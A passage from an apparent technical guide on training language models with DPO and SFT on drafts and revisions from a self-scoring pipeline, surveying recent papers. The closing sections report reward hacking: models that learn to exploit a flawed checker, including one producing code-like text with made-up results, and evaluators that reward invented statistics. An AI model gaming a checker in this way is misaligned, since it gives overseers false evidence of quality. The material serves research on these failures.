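| Qwen 3B answers over 1.5B answers | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 |

For the original data, models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them. Training on pairs from two small models worked just as well. The 3B model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, and the trained model scored well above both.

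Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to a self-training pipeline. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7. An operator could have a smaller model answer the logged requests, which would supply rejected answers even for requests where every draft scored 8. But the gain was small, and some of the differences between the two models' answers may be irrelevant to the task.

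### How far the two findings agree

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen model and had GPT-4o rate a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap added little, which would make sense if even their narrow gaps were past that point. Xiao and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since their narrowest gaps did badly while a wide range of moderate ones did about equally well. The results of all three papers are therefore consistent with pairs needing a clear difference but gaining little from a wider one. However, 0.55 points is the average gap across a dataset, not a minimum for each pair.

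They agree less about the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues found that its quality mattered up to about the level of the model being trained, but hardly beyond that. Pan and colleagues found large gains from improving it, though some of their lower-ranked answers may have been worse than what the model already wrote, which would explain part of the gains. Pan and colleagues' largest effects were also in conversational win rates, and their knowledge and mathematics scores changed by only a few points, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It is still unclear whether raising the quality of the chosen answer above the trained model's own level would keep improving conversational writing.

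A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain how a model can surpass its chosen answers. If chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_c$, so the model could at best imitate the chosen answers. In practice $\beta$ is often 0.1 or less, which raises the ratio to the tenth power or higher. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 30% of the chosen answers, 25% of the rejected ones and 25% of what the model writes before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model writes this kind 80% of the time. Real training stops far short of the optimum, but the headings experiment showed a shift in the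 same direction.

Training also amplifies any other difference between the two sets of answers, including differences unrelated to quality. Geng and colleagues also found that some positive gaps did harm. Tülu got worse after training on pairs with the 72B Qwen model's answer as the preferred one and the 32B or 14B model's answer as the rejected one. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, and since both were much better than Tülu's own, the model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

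In a self-scoring pipeline, the chosen answers are by construction at or slightly above the writer's usual level. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that such answers can still produce some improvement, provided the evaluator can identify a real difference. Pan and colleagues' results suggest choosing the best available answer carefully, without worrying much about which clearly worse answer to pair with it. They cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best answer with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

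### The model's own margin

The evaluator's score gap, also called the external or explicit margin, is the same whatever model the operator trains, but the margin inside the DPO loss, $\beta[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]$, depends on the model. Researchers call this the implicit margin because DPO treats $\beta\Delta(y)$ as a reward implied by the model's own probabilities. A large positive value means that the model has already learned the preference, and a negative value means that it favors the rejected output.

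Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the implicit margin is zero for every pair and can't guide data selection. Three 2025 papers work around this in different ways, and their advice conflicts.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$, which needs no reference model. They then rank pairs by the size of the external margin minus the size of the implicit one:

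$$M = |\text{external margin}| - |\text{implicit margin}|$$

If the reward model scores two answers 3 points apart and the language model's margin is 0.5, $M$ is 2.5 and the model can learn a lot from the pair. If the margin is already 2.8, $M$ is 0.2 and the pair ranks low. The absolute values guard against bad labels. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed values would give 11.7 and rank this mislabelled pair among the best, whereas subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7.

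Huang and colleagues trained two models with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs by this measure. Their length-controlled win rates were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than those of models trained on a random 40%. The method requires tuning $\beta$, which scales one margin relative to the other.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, instead keep the pairs where both margins are large. To get implicit margins, they trained a small Llama model by DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset and compared it with its untrained version. They convert each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, then combine the two probabilities by Bayes' rule:

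$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two moderately confident sources reinforce each other (0.8 and 0.7 give 0.90), while conflicting sources cancel out (0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5). The table shows win rates, judged by GPT-4 on three datasets, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways.

| Pairs used | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
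| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest external margin | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margin nearest zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
| Both margins combined | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Each margin alone did worse than random selection on at least one dataset, while the combination was best or close to it on all three. The two margins correlated only weakly, so the second adds information. Deng and colleagues also compared two external reward models of similar standing and found that some max-min pairs that one model scored far apart were scored close together by the other. This is a good reason to check a pipeline's widest gaps with a second evaluator.

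Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the reverse. They ignore the external margin and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margin, as measured by a separate model that has already had preference training, reasoning that these pairs are the hardest and most informative. They argue that the DPO gradient is strongest when the margin is small, but that applies to the margin of the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair, not to the separate model's margin.

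Their gains are also modest. On four datasets, training on the selected pairs gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10% of the data. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is over a point, although the selected pairs did better on all four datasets. Compared with training on all the data, the gain ranged from zero to 2.4 points.

| Evaluator's gap | Model's own margin | Huang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
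|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Large, same direction | Low priority | Keep | Drop |
| Wide | Near zero | Keep | Low priority | Keep |
| Wide | Large, opposite direction | Low priority | Drop | Keep |
| Narrow | Near zero | Low priority | Low priority | Keep |

The sharpest conflict is over pairs where the model's margin contradicts the label. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin and select these first, while Deng and colleagues found that training on them was disastrous. The models used to measure the margin may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on the same dataset, so a negative margin suggested that the label went against the dataset's general pattern and was probably wrong. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so its negative margins may often have reflected different preferences rather than wrong labels.

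For a pipeline's log, the evidence best supports using the implicit margin cautiously, to set aside pairs where it strongly contradicts the evaluator's scores. An operator who can fine-tune the writer can also compute the writer's probabilities for old texts, which the margin requires. Selecting a small fraction of the data is harder to justify, because the datasets in these papers had tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas 10% of the 3,300 pairs in the earlier example would be 330.

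### Losses that use the gap

Instead of discarding pairs with narrow gaps, a training method can ask less of them. DPO with an offset, or ODPO, subtracts an amount $\delta$ from the margin, and $\delta$ grows with the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta[\Delta(y_c)-\Delta(y_r)] - \delta\bigr)$$

Suppose the offset is 0.1 for each point of score gap, and training has brought two pairs to a margin of 0.3. Plain DPO gives both a loss of 0.55. With the offset, the first pair, scored 9 and 3, has a loss of 0.85, while the second, scored 7 and 6, has a loss of 0.60. The gradient weight is 0.57 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second, so training continues to separate the first pair more strongly.

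This makes sense if the gaps are accurate. With single whole-number scores, a one-point error changes the offset as much as a real one-point difference does, and a badly mistaken score trains the model strongly in the wrong direction. Averaged ratings would suit this loss much better. A plain minimum gap uses less of the score information but depends less on its accuracy.

Other methods set a target margin without using the evaluator's gap. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, with no reference model, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$ that is the same for every pair. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can be sensitive to $\gamma$. On pairs with narrow gaps, the model's win rate was 49.45% with $\gamma = 1$ but only 3.20% with $\gamma = 6$. On pairs with wide gaps, where $\beta$ was also larger, the win rate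 stayed between 30% and 32%.

Their alternative, ξ-DPO, replaces the difference with a ratio. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, the ratio margin is

$$m = \frac{a_c - a_r}{|a_c + a_r|}$$

$\beta$ cancels out of $m$, and because log-probabilities are never positive, $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. With $a_c = -0.8$ and $a_r = -1.2$, $m$ is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. Training minimises the squared shortfall from a target $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.35, the shortfall is 0.15 and the loss is 0.0225. Once a pair passes the target, its effect on training falls almost to zero. Without this cut-off, the squared loss would pull well-separated answers back together, and removing it lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%.

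Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ by computing $m$ for every pair before training and taking a high percentile of those values. They use the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which can separate answers of similar quality, and the 99.9th for data from a weaker one. On four combinations of model and dataset, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's and 5.0 to 12.9 points higher than DPO's. External reward models labelled all the data.

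Even in plain DPO, the choice of gap affects the best setting of $\beta$. Fan and colleagues cite results from β-DPO, an earlier variant, in which $\beta = 0.1$ gave a win rate of 43% on narrow-gap pairs but 7% on wide-gap ones, while $\beta = 0.5$ gave 33% and 31%. By contrast, Deng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ on wide-margin pairs and found that 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as a full dataset 20 times as large. The two findings suggest opposite choices of $\beta$ for wide gaps, so an operator who changes the minimum gap should test several values again.

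## Training on drafts and their revisions

Most pairs in a write-and-revise log consist of a draft and its revision, whereas most of the experiments on score gaps paired separate answers to one prompt. The revision can serve as an SFT target, or as the chosen answer in a DPO pair with the draft as the rejected answer, as in the two rows built from the tenant notice. Both uses rely on prompt substitution. The writer produced the revision from a long prompt containing the draft and the evaluator's comments, but the training example pairs the revision with the original request alone.

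### What prompt substitution teaches

Let $x$ be the request, $d$ the draft and $c$ the comments. The writer produced the revision $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x, d, c)$, but SFT raises $\pi(y \mid x)$. Over many runs, the training target is therefore the average of what the writer produces after all the drafts and comments that the request might lead to:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{d,\,c} P(d, c \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, d, c)$$

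A model that matched $q$ would produce in one call what the pipeline now produces in three. In the tenant notice, the evaluator commented that the draft omitted the hours and the offer of help. The request contained both, so a model can learn to include such details in its first draft.

Leaving the comments in the prompt during training mainly teaches the model to revise from comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning that kept the feedback in the prompt improved second attempts but did little for first ones. This training suits a pipeline that will keep revising, but not one whose operator wants to avoid the extra calls for revision.

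Substitution fails when the comments contain information that the request doesn't. Suppose the evaluator, with access to the building's records, comments that the notice should name the east lift. The revision names it, so the training row pairs a request that doesn't mention the lift with a response that does. Over many such rows, the model learns to invent plausible details.

A revision can also mention the process that produced it, such as by opening with "As suggested, I have added the hours". In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of leak in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a better-informed copy of the student. They gave the teacher a full solution, a plan or a list of subproblems, and some of the resulting students wrote about "the given solution" when they had only the question. With the extra information, a 4-billion-parameter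 Qwen model solved between 95.9% and 99.4% of 725 competition problems in at least one of eight attempts, up from 76.4%. But the students trained by those teachers scored 56%, 56% and 63% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while the baseline scored 66%.

The drop in scores is weak evidence by itself. AIME has thirty questions, and in their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that two runs with different random seeds can differ by up to fifteen points. The leaked phrases are stronger evidence. In another test, Du and colleagues gave the teacher a private graph of the solution's steps and let it briefly continue the student's text wherever teacher and student disagreed strongly. Within 16 tokens, 64 continuations contained a recognisable correction and 507 referred to the private graph.

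To find text that leaked from the comments, an operator can search revisions for phrases such as "as suggested" and compare every name, number and date with the request. The operator can also check for passages to which the writer assigns very low probability given the request alone. When Du and colleagues audited 15,043 teacher continuations, 91% of those to which the student assigned the lowest probability were leaks. An improbable passage in a revision may also come from the comments, but it may be the improvement itself, so a person should look at it before anyone deletes the row.

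### Constitutional AI's revision stage

The first stage of Constitutional AI already used prompt substitution in 2022. Bai and colleagues gave a helpful but not yet harmless assistant a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. They then asked it to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer in light of the critique. They dropped the critique and joined the rewritten answer to the original prompt, which gave them an exchange in the same format as the first, so they could repeat the cycle.

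In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", Bai et al. had an assistant critique and revise its responses to 182,831 prompts four times each, producing about 731,000 revisions. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of these revisions, without using evaluator scores to select among them. To preserve helpfulness, they also included ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless requests in the training set. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the original assistant, but also less helpful.

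The same assistant wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions. The outside evidence comes from reward models trained on human preferences, whose harmlessness scores rose with each revision while their helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues also read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later revisions was less clear. A pipeline whose criteria cover only one quality could improve that quality while worsening another, and its scores wouldn't show the decline.

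The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally better than the first answers. Asking for a rewrite without a critique worked about as well for large models, though not for small ones. Much of the improvement evidently came from the instruction to make the answer harmless. Comments about missing facts or weak arguments probably have to be more accurate, because the model must locate these faults before it can fix them.

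### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs from answers and their revisions. Two separate answers can differ in length, structure, tone and correctness, and DPO trains the model on every difference. Their method, CLAIR, reduces these differences by prompting a reviser to improve an answer while copying everything that needs no correction. The reviser is also told not to mention that the text is a revision. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

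To test the idea, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct. After filtering, the on-policy judge set had about 32,000 pairs and the other three had 29,000 each. In the table, word overlap is the share of all tokens in a pair that appear in both answers, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Word overlap | Edit distance |
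|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18.05% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.35% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's pairs were the most alike, but pairs of Llama's own answers came close. GPT-4-turbo also acted as the judge for the on-policy set.

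They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with two losses of their own. APO-zero pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, while APO-down pushes both down but lowers the rejected one's more. The figures are changes in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
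|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The 7.65-point gain raised Llama's score from 41.45% to 49.10% and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo. Using GPT-4-turbo's own answers as the chosen answers hurt performance under all of these losses, so answers from a stronger model were not enough to produce the gain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to the narrower contrast between each draft and its revision. The revisions also kept much of Llama's wording, which may have made them easier for Llama to learn from.

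The gain is less reliable than it looks. Averaged over all 18 checkpoints, it was 2.93 points. On a second version of the test, the best gains were 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for the on-policy judge set. The on-policy set did better than CLAIR on AlpacaEval 2. More than half of the extra correct answers came from the trivia questions in MixEval-Hard, while the score on its MMLU questions, which test academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

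GPT-4-turbo wrote every revision in the four datasets. On the same test, it scored 17 points higher than Llama did before training. The experiment therefore supports using small, targeted revisions as preference data, but it does not show that a model can improve by training on revisions of its own answers.

SFT on the CLAIR revisions raised scores by at most 0.65 points on one version of the test and 2.70 on the other. Prompt substitution alone therefore brought little improvement, even with revisions from a much stronger model.

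### How the chosen text can lose probability

Plain DPO's gain of only 0.55 points on CLAIR's revision pairs points to a weakness of the loss when two texts are nearly the same. Suppose the draft says "The lift will be closed on 14 May from 9:00 to 12:00. If you can't use the stairs, call us." The revision changes only 12:00 to 13:00. Let $s$ be the shared opening, $a$ and $b$ the revision's and the draft's versions of the hour (treated as single tokens), and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the shared ending. The quantity that DPO tries to increase is then

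$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(t_i \mid s, a, t_{<i})}{\pi(t_i \mid s, b, t_{<i})}$$

The opening has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels, and training on the pair doesn't directly make the opening more or less likely, however good it is. At the hour, training raises the model's raw score for "13" and lowers its raw score for "12" by the same amount, as the operator wants.

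The problem arises in the ending that both texts share, where training tries to make the same words more likely after the right hour, "13", and less likely after the wrong one, "12". The model's internal states at the two positions are almost the same, so the two updates nearly cancel. The remaining update changes each word's raw score roughly in proportion to its probability after "12" minus its probability after "13". If the next word has probability 0.6 after "12" and 0.9 after "13", its raw score falls in both texts.

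As a rough calculation, suppose "13" starts at a probability of 0.5 and "12" at 0.3. On a common scale, one small update raises the log-probability of "13" by 0.8. If each word of the ending has a single competitor and the probabilities just given, the update lowers its log-probability by 0.06 in the revision and by 0.24 in the draft. Over fourteen such words, the revision's log-probability drops by 0.84, more than the 0.8 gained on "13", so the revision as a whole becomes less likely. The training loss still falls because the draft's log-probability drops even more. The calculation covers only the model's last layer and ignores effects between positions, but it shows why a long draft and a revision that corrects one word of it are a risky training pair.

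Researchers call this fall likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPO-Positive, had shown it in controlled settings for pairs that differ by a few edits. In its own experiments in more general settings, similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted the fall, but the number of edits did not. A light edit is a warning sign, but a heavily reworded revision may also cause the fall.

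DPO does not always lower the probability of the chosen answer. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on an isolated pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one. The step also changed the probabilities of answers with similar meaning, and in a larger dataset this spillover between examples could lower the probability of chosen answers.

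The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that if the two texts together become less likely, that probability must move to answers outside the pair, which nobody scored. An overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this effect to DPO's tendency to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are right. A notice to tenants has many acceptable wordings, so a small shift may do no harm. But *Unintentional Unalignment* found serious harm in safety training, where many answers are also acceptable.

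### Losses that protect the chosen text

The APO losses treat the two texts separately. With $\Delta(y)$ as before, the change in a text's log-probability since the start of training, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta(y_c)\bigr) + \sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta(y_r)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta(y_c)\bigr) - \sigma\bigl(\beta\Delta(y_c) - \beta\Delta(y_r)\bigr)$$

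At the first update, APO-zero's gradient has the same direction as DPO's and half the size, but the two differ later. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the draft's log-probability has fallen by 40, and the revision's hasn't changed. DPO now gives both texts a weight of 0.018, so training on this pair has almost stopped. APO-zero gives the draft the same weight but gives the revision 0.25, so it continues to make the revision more likely. This agrees with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' observation that, on held-out pairs, DPO behaved at first like APO-zero and then like APO-down.

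Which variant suits a pair depends on how the chosen text compares with the model's usual writing. If a model's drafts normally score 9, training it to make an 8 more likely could make it worse, even though the 8 beat a 6. APO-down suits such pairs, and APO-zero suits revisions that are better than the model's normal first draft. A revision that rose from 3 to 6 may be no better than average, so an operator could reserve APO-zero for revisions that passed the threshold.

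DPO-Positive keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty when the chosen text becomes less likely than it was at the start. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used it to train a Polish language model after trying DPO and several other methods. They write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)\bigr] - \lambda\max\bigl(0, -\Delta(y_c)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

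with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$. If the chosen text's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected text's by 4, plain DPO has a loss of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.69 at the start. The penalty raises the loss to 2.44, so training pushes the chosen text back up. If the chosen text instead rises by 1 while the rejected one falls by 2, the penalty is zero and the loss is again 0.62. In this form $\beta$ doesn't multiply the penalty. A library that put the penalty inside the bracket would shrink it from 2.5 to 0.125 in the example, so the same $\lambda$ can mean very different things.

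According to *Rethinking DPO*, DPO-Positive still has DPO's problem because its penalty acts only once the chosen text's probability has dropped below its starting value. *DPO-Shift* (2025) scales down the rejected text's part of the loss, which weakens the push that lowers both texts' probabilities when they are similar. Another common remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen text.

Neither D'Oosterlinck and colleagues nor Ociepa and colleagues tested their loss on a model's revisions of its own drafts, so it is unclear which remedy works better for a self-revising pipeline. Whichever loss an operator uses, plotting the chosen texts' log-probabilities during training is useful because the loss alone won't show whether they fall.

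### Returning revised answers to the model

Several 2026 methods train a model on its revisions while it continues to write new ones. Song and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer a prompt, receive a written critique from the far larger Qwen3-235B, and try again. They then used the second attempt to train the model's response to the original prompt. Automatic checks supplied the rewards for puzzles and mathematics, and a model judged the creative writing.

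They weighted each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a right revision has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If they had subtracted the average reward of the revisions instead, the model would learn nothing from a group in which every revision was right, because every weight would be zero. When 95% of revisions are right, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight.

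The table shows results for first attempts made without feedback. Training used two attempts per prompt, except in the column for first attempts only. The writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | RL, first attempts only | RL, both attempts | Revisions trained onto the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
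| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 |

The gain was very large on the puzzles and small on general mathematics. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was right or wrong gave worse results, as did plain SFT on correct revisions, the version closest to what an operator can do with an old log. A second method trained the model to predict the critiques themselves and reached 88.0% on the puzzles, but it did less well on the two writing tests. This suggests that the evaluator's comments, which both SFT and DPO discard, could be useful for training.

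In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used one model both to write answers and to revise them, without a larger critic. An external answer key marked each answer right or wrong, and the model then rephrased right answers and started again on wrong ones. They kept only the revisions that the answer key marked correct, about 6,000.

The check seems to have been essential, because before training, revising raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 by only 1.1%, even when the prompt told it whether its first answer was right. After the first phase of training, revising raised the score by 5.0%. In that phase, the model learned to revise, and also to answer a question with one long text containing the first attempt, a transition phrase and the revision. This is nearly the opposite of prompt substitution, since the failed attempt stays in the target text.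 This training raised the model's average over eight mathematics and programming tests from 49.8% to 57.6%, compared with 54.3% for SFT on its correct answers alone.

The answers became very long because the model now made and corrected mistakes in them. A second phase removed most of this. The model answered a question, then learned to match the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy that also saw the finished answer and its mark. Answers became about half as long, and the average rose to 60.3%. The total gain was 10.5 points for Qwen and 10.4 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

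The content of the feedback also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher was given either a reference solution or a critique of the student's own steps. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution, copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting the faulty ones.

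With step-by-step critiques, the model got 35.83% of its test attempts right. That was 5.27 points more than with reference solutions and 16.11 points more than with GRPO, which rewarded only correct final answers. Reference solutions often used a different route or different notation, so the teacher lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in correct answers. Brief remarks such as "this step is correct" caused the same problem. Copying the correct parts verbatim limited the correction to the faulty part. CLAIR's reviser similarly copied what needed no change.

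These gains come from only 30 test problems with 12 attempts each, so 5.27 points is 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure, using the same 30 problems. The lead over GRPO may also come partly from a difference in modes. The teacher, which only scored the student's text, ran with the model's thinking mode on, while the student wrote with it off. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes that such a difference remains even when the teacher sees no reference, and much of the gain in its own experiments occurred without one. The comparison between critiques and reference solutions is cleaner because both teachers ran in the same mode.

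*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) also found critiques useful, including critiques by the model being trained, but the critic again had the reference solution. The paper acknowledges that such results don't show a model correcting itself unaided. An evaluator in a writing pipeline usually has no answer key or reference solution, and may be no larger than the writer model, so these gains are a poor guide to how much a pipeline would gain from its own comments.

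### Scoring the revision again

A revision can satisfy every comment and still answer the request worse than the draft did. If the evaluator wrongly complains that a notice is too formal, the writer may remove the phone number along with the formality. An evaluator that sees its earlier comments may then check mainly whether the writer followed them. A revision used for training should be judged on whether it answers the original request, because that request will be the prompt. Song and colleagues computed every reward against the original request, for second attempts as well as first ones.

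Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this check for image generation in *UniEvo-VL*. A critic found faults in an image and wrote an improved prompt, which guided a teacher copy of the generator. In one version, the generator first made a new image from the improved prompt, and the record entered training only if the critic accepted that image under the original prompt.

| Test | Before training | Without the second check | With the second check |
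|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.747 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| GenEval2 | 32.58 | 32.37 | 35.07 |
| Text in images | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.790 |

All three scores rose above the starting model's with the check, but two fell slightly below it without the check. The same kind of critic wrote the feedback and made the second check, so a check can remove some bad records even without outside judgement. The reason for the check is the same for letters and reports, though they are very different from images.

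The draft and its revision both need new scores. A pipeline revises only drafts that scored low, and some of them scored low by bad luck. If an evaluator has a reliability of 0.5 and an average score of 7, a draft that scored 5 would score 6 on average if resubmitted unchanged. One point of a revision's apparent gain can therefore be regression to the mean. The loop also stops as soon as a revision passes, which favours revisions with lucky scores.

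Scoring both texts again removes these two distortions. The evaluator should see the original request, the criteria and one text, without the comments or any sign of which text came first. For the 6,000 draft–revision pairs in the earlier example, this takes 12,000 calls, or less than $120 at Lambert's price of under a cent per judgement. Rescoring can't remove errors that the writer and evaluator share, and these errors can raise scores from one revision to the next without improving quality.

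In that example, 600 revisions scored lower than their drafts. Some will turn out equal or better after rescoring, and pairs that remain within a point of each other are best left out. Where the draft still scores more than a point higher, the builder can swap the labels so that the draft becomes the chosen answer. Ociepa and colleagues did this with their preference data whenever the rejected answer had the higher score. They also dropped pairs with scores less than two points apart, and people then reviewed the whole dataset.

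A swapped pair, in which the draft beat its revision, probably teaches less than an ordinary one. The writer already produces texts like the draft from the request alone, and it would seldom produce the failed revision without the comments, so there is little bad behaviour to unlearn. But if every chosen text is a revision, DPO can learn to prefer whatever revisions have in common, such as extra length or a more cautious tone. A few hundred swapped pairs make that shortcut less reliable. The drafts in these pairs failed the threshold once, so they belong in the SFT file only if their new scores pass it.

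## Errors shared by the writer and the evaluator

Rescoring won't reveal a flaw the evaluator can't detect. If the evaluator and the writer are the same model, the gap in knowledge that caused the flaw can also make the evaluator miss it. The evaluator then passes the flawed output, and training on it makes the flaw more likely.

Shared errors do more harm than random ones, even when they are no more frequent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts have a serious flaw, and there are ten kinds of flaw with ten drafts each. One evaluator misses 30% of flaws at random. Another always detects seven kinds and never detects the other three. Both pass 30 flawed drafts along with the 900 good ones. After filtering by the first evaluator, each kind of flaw appears in about 0.3% of the remaining drafts, down from 1%. After filtering by the second, seven kinds are gone, but the other three each appear in about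 1.1%, slightly more than before. Requiring every draft to pass twice would cut the first evaluator's 30 flawed drafts to about 9, but the second evaluator would still pass all 30.

Training on preference pairs can make a flaw worse if the evaluator rewards it instead of just missing it. Random errors mislabel pairs in both directions, so their effects partly cancel. But if the evaluator consistently scores invented statistics as useful detail, the pairs train the model to invent more of them.

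*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems by deliberately adding errors to a checker that had the right answers. Random errors only slowed training, even when the checker rejected half of the right answers. Systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur. A single round of SFT or DPO on a fixed log gives the model no chance to search for such loopholes, but the model can still learn any that the log already contains.

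*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar experiments, describes a case closer to a model marking its own work. Replacing correct reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. In another experiment in the review, training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved a model, but training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left it worse than before. These figures come from reinforcement learning and aren't cut-offs for a writing evaluator.

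### Scores that rise with the conversation

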